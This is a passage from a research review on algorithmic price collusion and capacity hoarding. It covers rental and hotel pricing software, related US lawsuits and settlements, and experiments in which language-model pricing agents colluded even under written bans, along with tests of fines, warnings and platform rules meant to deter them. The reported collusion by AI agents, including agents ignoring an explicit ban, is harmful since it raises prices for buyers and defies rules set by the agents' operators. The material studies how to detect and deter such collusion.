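Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each flat in 2019. They put the total at about $105 million a month for 4.2 million flats and about $1.5 billion a year, although twelve months at $105 million come to $1.26 billion. The estimate leaves out any rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software but could charge more because their competitors used it.

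The $25 also measures only the effect of coordination, not the software's total effect on rents. In Seattle in 2009, landlords using the software charged less than other landlords because better forecasting lowered their rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects were pushing rents up. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise estimates only the harm from coordination, not any benefit from more responsive prices.

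The effect is modest partly because most tenants have other options. About 79% of tenants who leave a building in the data because of its rent choose housing outside the data, so landlords who coordinate recover few of the tenants they lose. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose analysis appears in a PYMNTS article, add that nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a competitor. A landlord then gains little from a competitor's agreement not to take its tenants.

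They also point out that a landlord may leave a flat empty in case someone will pay more for it later, just as a battery owner may wait for a better price. Software that forecasts demand well could therefore recommend higher rents and more vacancies without any coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim's test doesn't model this choice, but they argue that waiting matters less for long leases than for hotel rooms, because the rent lost on one empty day is a small part of a year's rent.

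Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing data can, in theory, change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit. They are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion. Their draft is preliminary, but it addresses a gap in the earlier test, which compares only two explanations and could favour one even if both are incomplete.

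None of these field studies covers language models that set prices. The petrol data end in 2018 and the rent data in 2019, so the results can't show whether the collusion seen in experiments with language models also happens in real shops.

### Power stations and drivers that hold back supply

There is older and clearer evidence of withholding, although people made the decisions. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices rose to many times their earlier level. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what prices would have been if power companies had been unable to influence them. They divided the increase in spending from the summer of 1999 to the summer of 2000 into three parts.

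| Source of the increase | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher production costs | 21% | $1.5 billion |
| Profits that cheaper plants would also have earned under competition | 20% | $1.4 billion |
| Market power | 59% | $4.1 billion |

Total spending rose from $2.04 billion to $8.98 billion. In the first two years after the market opened in 1998, prices were close to competitive levels when demand was low and well above them in the summer. This fits the theory of pivotal sellers.

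*A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market During Summer 2000* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) examines output as well as prices, because high prices don't show how much power companies held back. It compares what plants produced in high-price hours with what would have been profitable to produce for a company that couldn't affect the price. The plants produced less, and Joskow and Kahn concluded that suppliers had withheld power.

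Both studies depend on good estimates of cost. Natural gas and pollution permits became much more expensive in 2000, and an idle plant may have broken down. However, the costs of a gas-fired plant, unlike those of a battery, are fairly easy to estimate from the price of gas and the plant's efficiency.

Each California company was large enough to affect the price, but a single ride-hailing driver usually isn't, so drivers have to log off together. Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of this in the fares they had recorded by separating slow changes from fast ones. A morning rush might raise fares gradually over an hour or two. A group of drivers logging off could cause a sudden jump, but so could the arrival of a full plane.

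The California auction and the ride-hailing formula both raise prices automatically when supply falls, regardless of the cause. In Schröder and colleagues' example, the formula doesn't distinguish between a driver who has gone home and one who is waiting nearby for a higher fare. Software that controlled a power station or a fleet of cars would have the same incentive to withhold supply as the people in these cases, but data on human decisions can't show whether it would respond in the same way.

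### What researchers can't see in prices

Market data usually don't include the pricing algorithm. If two petrol stations always match each other's price cuts, their software may have learned to punish undercutting, or their owners may have chosen a price-matching rule from a menu. The owners may also have bought the same software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software at petrol stations because separate programs that learn to collude call for different policies than one program shared by competitors.

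Even when researchers know which program a firm uses, they may not know how it works. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways rental software could produce coordinated prices. Its designers might have told it to maximise joint profits, or it might have learned to do so. It might have underestimated how many tenants would leave after a rent increase, perhaps because it ignored competitors' responses, as Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers do. The rents could look the same in each case, although the designers' intentions would be very different.

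Fish and colleagues found that the wording of a language model's instructions also affects the prices it sets. An economist with only price data might attribute this effect to costs or demand. To find the real cause, they would need the prompts and the model's records, which firms seldom publish voluntarily.

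## Court and agency records on pricing algorithms

Lawsuits can force firms to hand over records that economists rarely see, such as internal emails, training slides and descriptions of how their software works. But a complaint contains only what the accusing side chose to include, and a settlement usually leaves the claims untested. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early considers only whether the claims would be plausible if the alleged facts were true. None of the rulings below followed a trial.

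### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, so anyone suing under it must show some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar prices are not enough, because each seller may be responding to its own costs, customers and rivals, and a court could hardly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or an exchange of assurances. As a result, tacit collusion can be legal. Two independent agents that learned to punish each other's price cuts, as Calvano's did, would probably fall outside Section 1 if their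 owners had no understanding with each other.

Agents that negotiate minimum prices in writing are a harder case, because their messages look like an agreement but the agents' owners may not know about the messages. None of the courts discussed below had to decide whether software can make an agreement on a firm's behalf.

### What landlords shared with RealPage

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, the rental software company, in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes three programs: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and LRO. Users of the first two allegedly sent RealPage each flat's actual rent after discounts, the length and status of its lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied.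 RealPage updated these data every night. The two programs priced about 3 million flats, and RealPage had data on more than 16 million through its other products.

The complaint relies partly on testimony from a director at Greystar, one of the landlords, who said she understood that Greystar and its competitors had agreed to pool their data. Her testimony is stronger evidence than the complaint's own descriptions of what landlords intended, but the defendants never challenged it at trial.

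According to the complaint, AIRM used competitors' private data at three stages: to train its models, to recommend a rent for each type of flat, and to adjust the rents of individual flats. Some of the rules favoured higher rents. The software would not recommend a rent below a minimum calculated from competing buildings, but could recommend one above the corresponding maximum. It also raised the price of leases ending when many other flats were due to become vacant, but had no rule to lower the price of leases ending when few were.

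Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or choose another. Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection, and a RealPage adviser could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically. The default limits on these automatic changes were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $1,500 could rise to $1,620 within a week without anyone approving it. Cao and Hu's theory of shared advice assumes that sellers rarely override the advice, and these features would have discouraged them from doing so.

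RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the landlord's price was within 1% of it. By this measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The Justice Department argues that this understates the software's influence, because more than 85% of prices were within 5% of the recommendation. That is weak evidence of influence, because the range is wide. For a recommended rent of $1,500, it runs from $1,425 to $1,575, so a landlord that ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent of $1,450 would still fall within it. The adjustments to individual flats are better evidence, because according to the complaint they used competitors' data even if the landlord had rejected the recommendation.

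Landlords also allegedly contacted each other directly. In April 2022, an executive at LivCor asked a counterpart at its competitor Camden whether they should raise charges for "rentable items" by 20%. The Camden executive replied, "I like your thinking." If such exchanges were common, people may have caused some of the coordination that Calder-Wang and Kim found in rents.

Their study also found signs of coordination among users of LRO. According to the complaint, LRO relied mainly on competitor information that landlords collected from public websites or by contacting competitors, then entered themselves. If both accounts are right, landlords may be able to coordinate through a shared program even if it doesn't automatically pool their private data.

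### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms that RealPage accepted in November 2025.

| Practice | Settlement |
|---|---|
| Using competitors' private data to recommend rents | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on private data | Data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| A firm minimum rent but a flexible maximum | Equal flexibility in both directions, set by the landlord |
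| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Pressing landlords to accept | No requirements or incentives |
| Reducing the target number of leases | No artificial reductions |

The last term comes closest to a rule against capacity withholding. The software sets a target for the number of flats to let by a certain date, and a lower target can raise the recommended rent even if more flats are empty.

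The judgment makes an exception for buildings with less than two years of data. If the owner has no comparable building of its own, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also keep using some survey data collected before 30 September 2024. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four.

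RealPage faces no financial penalty under its antitrust settlement with the Justice Department, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by either side. A judge approved the settlement in May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026), so the court never decided whether RealPage had broken the law or raised rents. RealPage maintains that its use of private data lowered rents.

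The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asks how the settlement would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. The objection has some force because competing landlords may still use the same program, and it may still use the rents they advertise. The settlement removes one way of coordinating, but it doesn't require the software to recommend competitive rents.

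Several landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 flats, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. That is less than $9 per flat, compared with the $25 a month that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to coordination. A payment this small may cost less than a trial, so it is weak evidence of whether the claims were true. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

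### Two hotel cases about the same software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. Two appeals courts reached opposite results in their cases.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate software contracts together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Hotels' private data | No claim that Cendyn pooled them | Cendyn allegedly pooled them |
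| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | Allegedly 90% |
| Overriding a recommendation | Required permission | Required permission, allegedly for extreme circumstances only |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The Las Vegas guests originally claimed that the hotels agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's recommendations. A lower court found too little to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, therefore considers only the contracts between Cendyn and each hotel. Each contract required Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it, but did not limit how the hotel competed for guests. Bea compares the software to market research, which several hotels could buy from the same firm and still compete.

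The opinion is narrower than its result suggests. Bea notes that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control over its prices, which could matter for AI agents that set prices without human approval. The Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026.

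In the Atlantic City case, the guests claimed that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on its competitors' private data, and knew that its competitors knew this too. The Third Circuit held on 29 July 2026 that their allegations, taken together, made an agreement plausible. It didn't matter that the hotels had adopted the software over a span of 14 years, because the alleged conspiracy was in how they used it later. The hotels' freedom to override recommendations didn't rule out an agreement either, since a cartel's members can agree on prices without always charging them.

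The court gave particular weight to the hotels' casinos, which can make it profitable to fill rooms at lower rates. Suppose a hotel can fill 75 rooms at $150 a night or 80 at $140. The lower rate reduces room revenue from $11,250 to $11,200, and if each extra guest costs $20 to serve, the hotel is $150 worse off. But if each of the five extra guests also brings the casino a profit of $60, the hotel gains $150. The guests claimed that the hotels kept raising rates while their rooms emptied, and the court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

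Tacit collusion is another explanation, because a hotel gains few guests from a price cut that its rivals match. The court acknowledged that firms in concentrated markets may avoid price cuts for this reason, but it thought the casino profits and the pooled data suggested more than tacit collusion. The Ninth Circuit was less suspicious of a similar change in Las Vegas. Judge Bea writes that a shift from filling rooms to maximising profit, if it happened, would not by itself be anticompetitive.

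The Atlantic City figures are also hard to interpret. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. But one of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened in 2018. It could have drawn guests from the others, and if the total includes its revenue, that would account for part of the increase. Its opening doesn't easily explain why the other hotels raised their rates, because a new competitor should normally push rates down.

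The guests alleged the 90% acceptance rate in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The rate may mean that hotels had handed over their pricing, or only that they trusted the forecasts. In the Las Vegas case, the figure came from Cendyn's general marketing, and the record did not contain the rate for the hotels being sued.

The Third Circuit is the first federal appeals court to let claims of price-fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such cases depend on whether the software allegedly pooled competitors' private data. That reading fits both opinions better than the view that the courts flatly disagree. Neither court determined how the software worked, and the Atlantic City guests still have to prove their claims.

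### Amazon's Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces US competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023. Part of its complaint concerns an algorithm called Project Nessie, which allegedly predicted for which products other online shops would follow a price increase. Amazon allegedly raised its prices on those products and kept them high once the other shops had followed. The FTC alleges that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion, and that Amazon switched it off during busy shopping periods, when it expected more scrutiny.

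Amazon acknowledges that Nessie existed but disputes its purpose. The company says the project was meant to stop automatic price matching from making prices unsustainably low, and that it ran on a subset of products for a few years before being dropped because it didn't work as intended. The two accounts are partly compatible, because software that prevents a price war can also keep prices above the competitive level.

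The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not always require an agreement. The agency does not claim that Amazon agreed on these prices with other shops. In September 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's claims, and the court later scheduled a trial for February 2027. A decision on Nessie could show whether Section 5 covers a firm that raises prices because it predicts that rivals' software will follow, but it would be less helpful against agents whose owners had no such plan.

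### New rules and agents that were never told to collude

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm to adopt its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. They still have to show conspiracy or coercion, so the law would not cover separate agents that learned to keep prices high by themselves.

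New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, bans software that collects data on rents or leases from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords break the law if they knowingly or recklessly set rents with such software. The law applies even if the data are public and nobody told the software to collude. It could therefore cover a shared agent that raised rents without being told to, but only in housing. It is less clear whether the law covers a landlord's own agent that reads competitors' public listings. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates the right to free speech.

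The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on exclusionary abuses deal with Article 102 of the EU treaty, which applies to dominant firms and requires neither an agreement nor proof of intent. A dominant firm could be liable if its agent tied up capacity and shut out rivals, even if the firm had never told the agent to do so. High prices alone do not exclude anyone, so tacit collusion between agents is outside the guidelines' main subject. Agreements between firms come under Article 101, which also covers looser forms of coordination but requires some contact or understanding between the firms.

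Ordinary cartel law was enough in the case of the two poster sellers, described in the UK CMA's March 2026 publication on AI and collusion, because people had made the agreement. UK law, like EU law, does not normally treat independent reactions to a rival's prices as an agreement. However, the CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if some feature of it harms competition, even when no firm has broken the law. Of the powers described here, this one best suits cases where separate agents learned to collude without instructions, although the CMA can impose remedies only after an investigation and cannot use them to punish past conduct.

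## Tests of measures against collusion and hoarding

Lawsuits over pricing software take years, and agents that learned to collude without instructions may not have broken any law. Researchers have therefore tested measures that act on the agents while a market is running. Some are instructions about what not to do, while others change how profitable collusion is.

### A written ban and an outside enforcer

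*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Lin and colleagues' Cournot market, where two firms can avoid competing by each selling only one of two products. It paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with each other and with copies of themselves, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime.

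- With no rule, the firms only had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
- With a written ban, their instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the products and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. Nothing happened to firms that broke the ban.
- With enforcement, a conventional program checked the firms' output every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and could finally suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that returned to selling both products could regain good standing.

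The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated sales of each product were, compared with the single-round equilibrium. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In equilibrium the shares are about 64% and 36%, so concentration is 0.54. If each firm sells only one product, concentration is 1, or 86% higher, and the rating is severe.

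| | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the rating for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

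The likely reason is that dividing the products still raised each firm's profit from $1,444 to $1,800 a round under the ban. The firms were also still instructed to maximise profit, and even the text of the ban included that instruction. With enforcement, the lowest fine would cut a firm's profit from $1,800 to $1,170.

The fines may not be the only cause of the lower ratings. Before each decision, firms under enforcement read a notice that described what the program was monitoring and advised them to sell both products. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The program also punished the behaviour that the ratings measure, so a lower rating doesn't by itself show that buyers paid less.

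### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a firm that colludes earns an extra $\Delta\pi$ per round, and that in each round there is a chance $p$ that it has to pay a penalty $S$. Collusion then costs it $pS$ per round on average, so it doesn't pay if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

In the Cournot example, the gain is $356 per round. If the enforcer catches the firms every time, a penalty of $356 is enough. The penalty has to be $1,422 if it catches them in one round out of four, and $3,556 if it catches them in one out of ten. The gain and the chance of being caught must cover the same period. An enforcer that checks only once every ten rounds has to take away ten rounds of gains.

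The share of profit that a penalty must take to deter collusion varies between markets. The gain from colluding is 20% of each firm's collusive profit in this example but 59% in Lee's four-seller market, where competition leaves sellers with much less. A penalty somewhat smaller than the gain may also work, because it only has to make undercutting attractive. Sellers in Lee's market gain 0.120 a round by colluding, but with a discount factor of 0.9, an average penalty of 0.092 a round would be enough to make a seller undercut if it then stopped paying the penalty.

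This arithmetic may explain why another experiment with fines was less successful. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acted as a "Warden" that could fine the two or three sellers in a Bertrand market. Its fines generally came to a few per cent of total profit and had little effect on collusion. When the sellers were given certain instructions, the fines didn't reduce collusion at all. They also made the market less efficient.

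### Warnings, damages and a third seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures in Calvano's two-seller market. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and received one of Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions. The first set had led to higher prices than the second. Each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds.

The first measure warned the sellers in their instructions that a regulator was monitoring the market and that persistently high prices might lead to penalties. The second deducted expected damages from the profits the sellers saw, without telling them why. The third added another seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. Adding this seller lowers the competitive price for the other two from 1.47 to 1.39.

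The collusion index in the table uses prices instead of profits.

| Measure | Price, first instructions | Price, second instructions | Index, first instructions | Runs above the competitive price, first instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

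The warning seems to have worked better than the written ban in the Cournot market, but seven runs with one model are weak evidence. The ban had opposite effects on GPT-5 Mini and Grok, so a firm or regulator shouldn't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

The damages depend on how far and for how long prices have exceeded the competitive level. Garra took this idea from a theory by Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually charges. Damages that grow with the overcharge give a cartel a reason to keep the overcharge small, while a fixed fine is the same however large the overcharge is.

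With Garra's settings, two sellers that kept charging the monopoly price of 1.93 would lose almost half their profit to damages and earn less than they would under competition. But they would still earn more at 1.65 than at the competitive price, so the damages remove only part of the incentive to collude. The agents settled well below 1.65, which suggests they were not calculating their best response to the penalty.

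The third seller had the largest effect, although its price was usually above the new competitive price. Calvano's Q-learning sellers also colluded much less when a competitor entered and left at random. But a regulator can't add a seller as easily as it can issue a warning, because someone has to supply real goods. Garra points out that prices below the competitive level may be a sign of too much pressure.

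Replacing the colluding sellers doesn't necessarily help. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small trial in a market like Calvano's, in which two sellers running on GPT-6-Luna colluded in three of five runs. New sellers started near the highest price they were shown, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing the sellers ended the collusion but raised prices further. In Agrawal and colleagues' metals auction, prices did not change for ten more rounds after the researchers removed the pressure from the CEO, even when they also erased the sellers' memories and chat. Sellers without memories matched the prices in the public trading record. The auction is a hard test for any remedy because no seller in it gains by undercutting.

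### Platforms that steer buyers towards lower prices

A shopping platform can reward price cuts without proving collusion. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two ways to do this, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. The detailed results below come from the working paper (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020).

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest product. In the two-seller market, this lowered prices by 7%, but buyers' surplus also fell by about 7%, because buyers lost the choice between two different products. Without steering, the sellers charged an average of 1.68. By the demand formula, the price would have to fall to about 1.51, a 10% cut, for buyers who see only one product to be as well off as before. When the products were more alike, buyers lost less by seeing only one, and their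 surplus rose by 35% as prices fell by 8%.

The second rule also protects a seller that has cut its price. The cheapest seller keeps its prominent position in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin (0.30 here). Rivals then have to charge much less to win back their customers, which makes retaliation expensive. In the market with less similar products, prices fell by 18% and buyers' surplus rose by 25% when the platform steered 96% of buyers and showed the rest both products.

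But the way sellers learn can make the rule less effective. Most of the benefit disappeared when the platform steered every buyer, because a hidden seller then sells nothing over a wide range of prices and can't learn which of those prices would be better. A larger protected margin has a similar effect. The results also depended on how fast the sellers learned and how much they explored. With 70% of buyers steered, the second rule helped buyers in 68% of the combinations tested and the simpler rule in 13%. With three sellers, the figures were 98% and 0%.

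The platform may not want to use such rules either. If it takes a share of sales revenue, lower prices reduce its income unless they attract more customers. To offset this loss under the second rule, the number of customers would have to grow by 2% for every 1% rise in buyers' surplus when products are less similar, and by 0.3% when they are more similar.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022), the platform learned its own rule. The platform chose a maximum price and hid any seller that charged more. Two Q-learning sellers ended up at about 1.24, the lowest price on their list that covered their cost of 1. Buyers could still choose between the products, and their surplus was almost as high as it could be.

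However, 1.24 is below the competitive price of 1.47, so the platform had in effect learned to set a strict price cap. When the sellers' cost rose to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed cap left buyers with no surplus. A rule that used the sellers' current prices worked much better, but only after the researchers had also trained it with random prices. A fixed cap is therefore risky where costs change and the platform can't see them.

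### Rules for scarce capacity

Electricity markets, airports and securities auctions have long had rules against withholding and hoarding, but researchers have done little to test them with AI agents. The table shows how four of these rules would apply to earlier examples. Firm A is the pivotal seller in the electricity auction, the input buyer is the large firm that buys an input it doesn't need, and the contractor is the one that books all of its rival's capacity in the COALESCE market.

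| Rule | Honest profit | Profit from withholding or hoarding | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A must offer everything at no more than cost plus 10% | $0 | $760 | $40 |
| The input buyer loses units it doesn't use | $1,406 | $1,463 | Below $1,406 |
| The input buyer may buy at most two of the 20 units | $1,406 | $1,463 | $1,432 |
| The contractor pays a deposit of 0.2 per unit, returned if it uses the unit | 7.5 | 15 | 5 |

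A duty to offer available capacity stops firm A from leaving units out of the auction, but it is of little use alone because A could still price them too high to sell. In 2001, US regulators ordered power companies in California to offer all their available power, and also limited its price. Prices fell sharply that summer, but gas became cheaper and people used less electricity, so the order's effect is uncertain. In Kell and colleagues' simulation, generators always had to offer every plant, but a learning algorithm that controlled enough of them still raised prices.

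A cap on the offers of pivotal sellers deals with this problem. PJM, the largest US electricity market, checks whether it could meet demand without certain groups of sellers and, if not, can limit their offers to about cost plus 10%. Under such a cap, Firm A would gain nothing by holding back capacity, and buyers would pay $22 per unit instead of $60. In the closest test with a learning algorithm, the same simulation by Kell and colleagues, a lower cap on every seller's offers kept prices down however much capacity the algorithm controlled.

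Such a cap is hard to set for battery operators, who may have good reason to ask far more than the average price. If the cap is too low, they will often sell too early and have no charge left when buyers need power most.

Hoarding capacity is profitable only while rivals can't use it, so taking back unused reservations removes the benefit, while the hoarder still has to pay for them. At busy European airports, an airline normally has to use a series of take-off and landing slots at least 80% of the time to keep it for the next season. This makes it harder to hold slots without using them, but it can also waste capacity. In the pandemic winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa said it would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots. A similar rule for computing time could lead agents to run pointless jobs to keep their reservations.

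A deposit makes idle reservations more expensive but costs little to a buyer that uses what it books. In the COALESCE example, the contractor gains 7.5 by booking 50 units it doesn't need, so any deposit above 0.15 per unit makes this unprofitable. The fake requests for 25 units raised its profit by 6.25, so deterring them would take a deposit above 0.25 per unit. An honest client whose plans change also loses its deposit. US grid operators now demand larger deposits from developers who want to connect new power plants, and charge many of those who withdraw. They changed how they process applications at the same time, so the effect of the deposits is hard to isolate. In the nearest experiment with AI agents, Huang and colleagues charged an $80 fee for moving another agent up a queue. The fee shortened an alliance but also reduced the number of finished jobs.

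Limits per buyer keep anyone from taking enough to cause a shortage. The US Treasury doesn't award any single bidder more than 35% of the securities in an auction. In the input example, a limit of two units cuts the gain from hoarding by about half but doesn't eliminate it, because even the first idle unit is profitable. A limit also has to be high enough for buyers with a real need, and enforcing it requires reliable checks on who is buying. The investment bank Salomon Brothers admitted in 1991 that it had broken the Treasury's limit. None of the experiments described here has tested AI agents under such a limit, or under a rule that buyers lose reservations they don't use.

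### False alarms and lost efficiency

All these measures can harm sellers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an enforcer checks 1,000 sellers, of which 50 collude. If it catches 80% of the colluders and wrongly accuses 5% of the others, it will accuse 40 guilty sellers and about 48 innocent ones.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a seller that may have to pay anyway has less to lose by colluding. If $f$ is the chance that a competitive seller has to pay the penalty, the condition becomes

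$$(p-f)\,S \ge \Delta\pi$$

In the Cournot example with a 25% chance of detection, a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the necessary penalty from $1,422 to $1,778.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their program's thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but their results don't show how often false alarms occurred. The program issued a warning, fine or suspension in 81 of the 90 runs. Only nine runs had no such action, so at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with the mildest rating that occurred must have had one. The firms in those runs may have started to collude and then stopped, as the researchers intended, or the program may have acted against firms that were competing. The researchers could have counted the mistakes if they had included firms they knew to be competitive.

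A regulator can protect innocent sellers by giving them the benefit of the doubt about their costs. Hartline and colleagues use the term "plausible non-collusion" for outcomes that would be competitive under some possible level of cost or demand, even if the regulator doesn't know the true level. This works best where costs fall within a narrow range, and battery costs don't.

Testing for punishment instead of high prices can also mislead enforcers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the best-known test on Q-learning sellers, in which prices drop after a forced cut and then recover. It found high prices but no sign that the threat of punishment was sustaining them, and warned that the pattern only looks like retaliation. An enforcer that relied on this pattern could wrongly accuse sellers of punishing price cuts. If it required proof of real punishment, it would not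 act against high prices that arise without it, even though they harm buyers just as much.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* reports that coordination on advertising bids can lower prices, so a ban on all coordination between algorithms could raise some prices. Idle capacity can be useful too, because a cloud provider needs spare machines in case others fail, and a power plant has to stop for repairs. A rule that treats all idle capacity as hoarding would make such reserves more expensive.

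A learning regulator doesn't necessarily strike a better balance than fixed rules. According to Brero and colleagues, Abada and Lambin tried one in their simulated electricity market, and it left the market worse off than the collusion it was meant to prevent would have.
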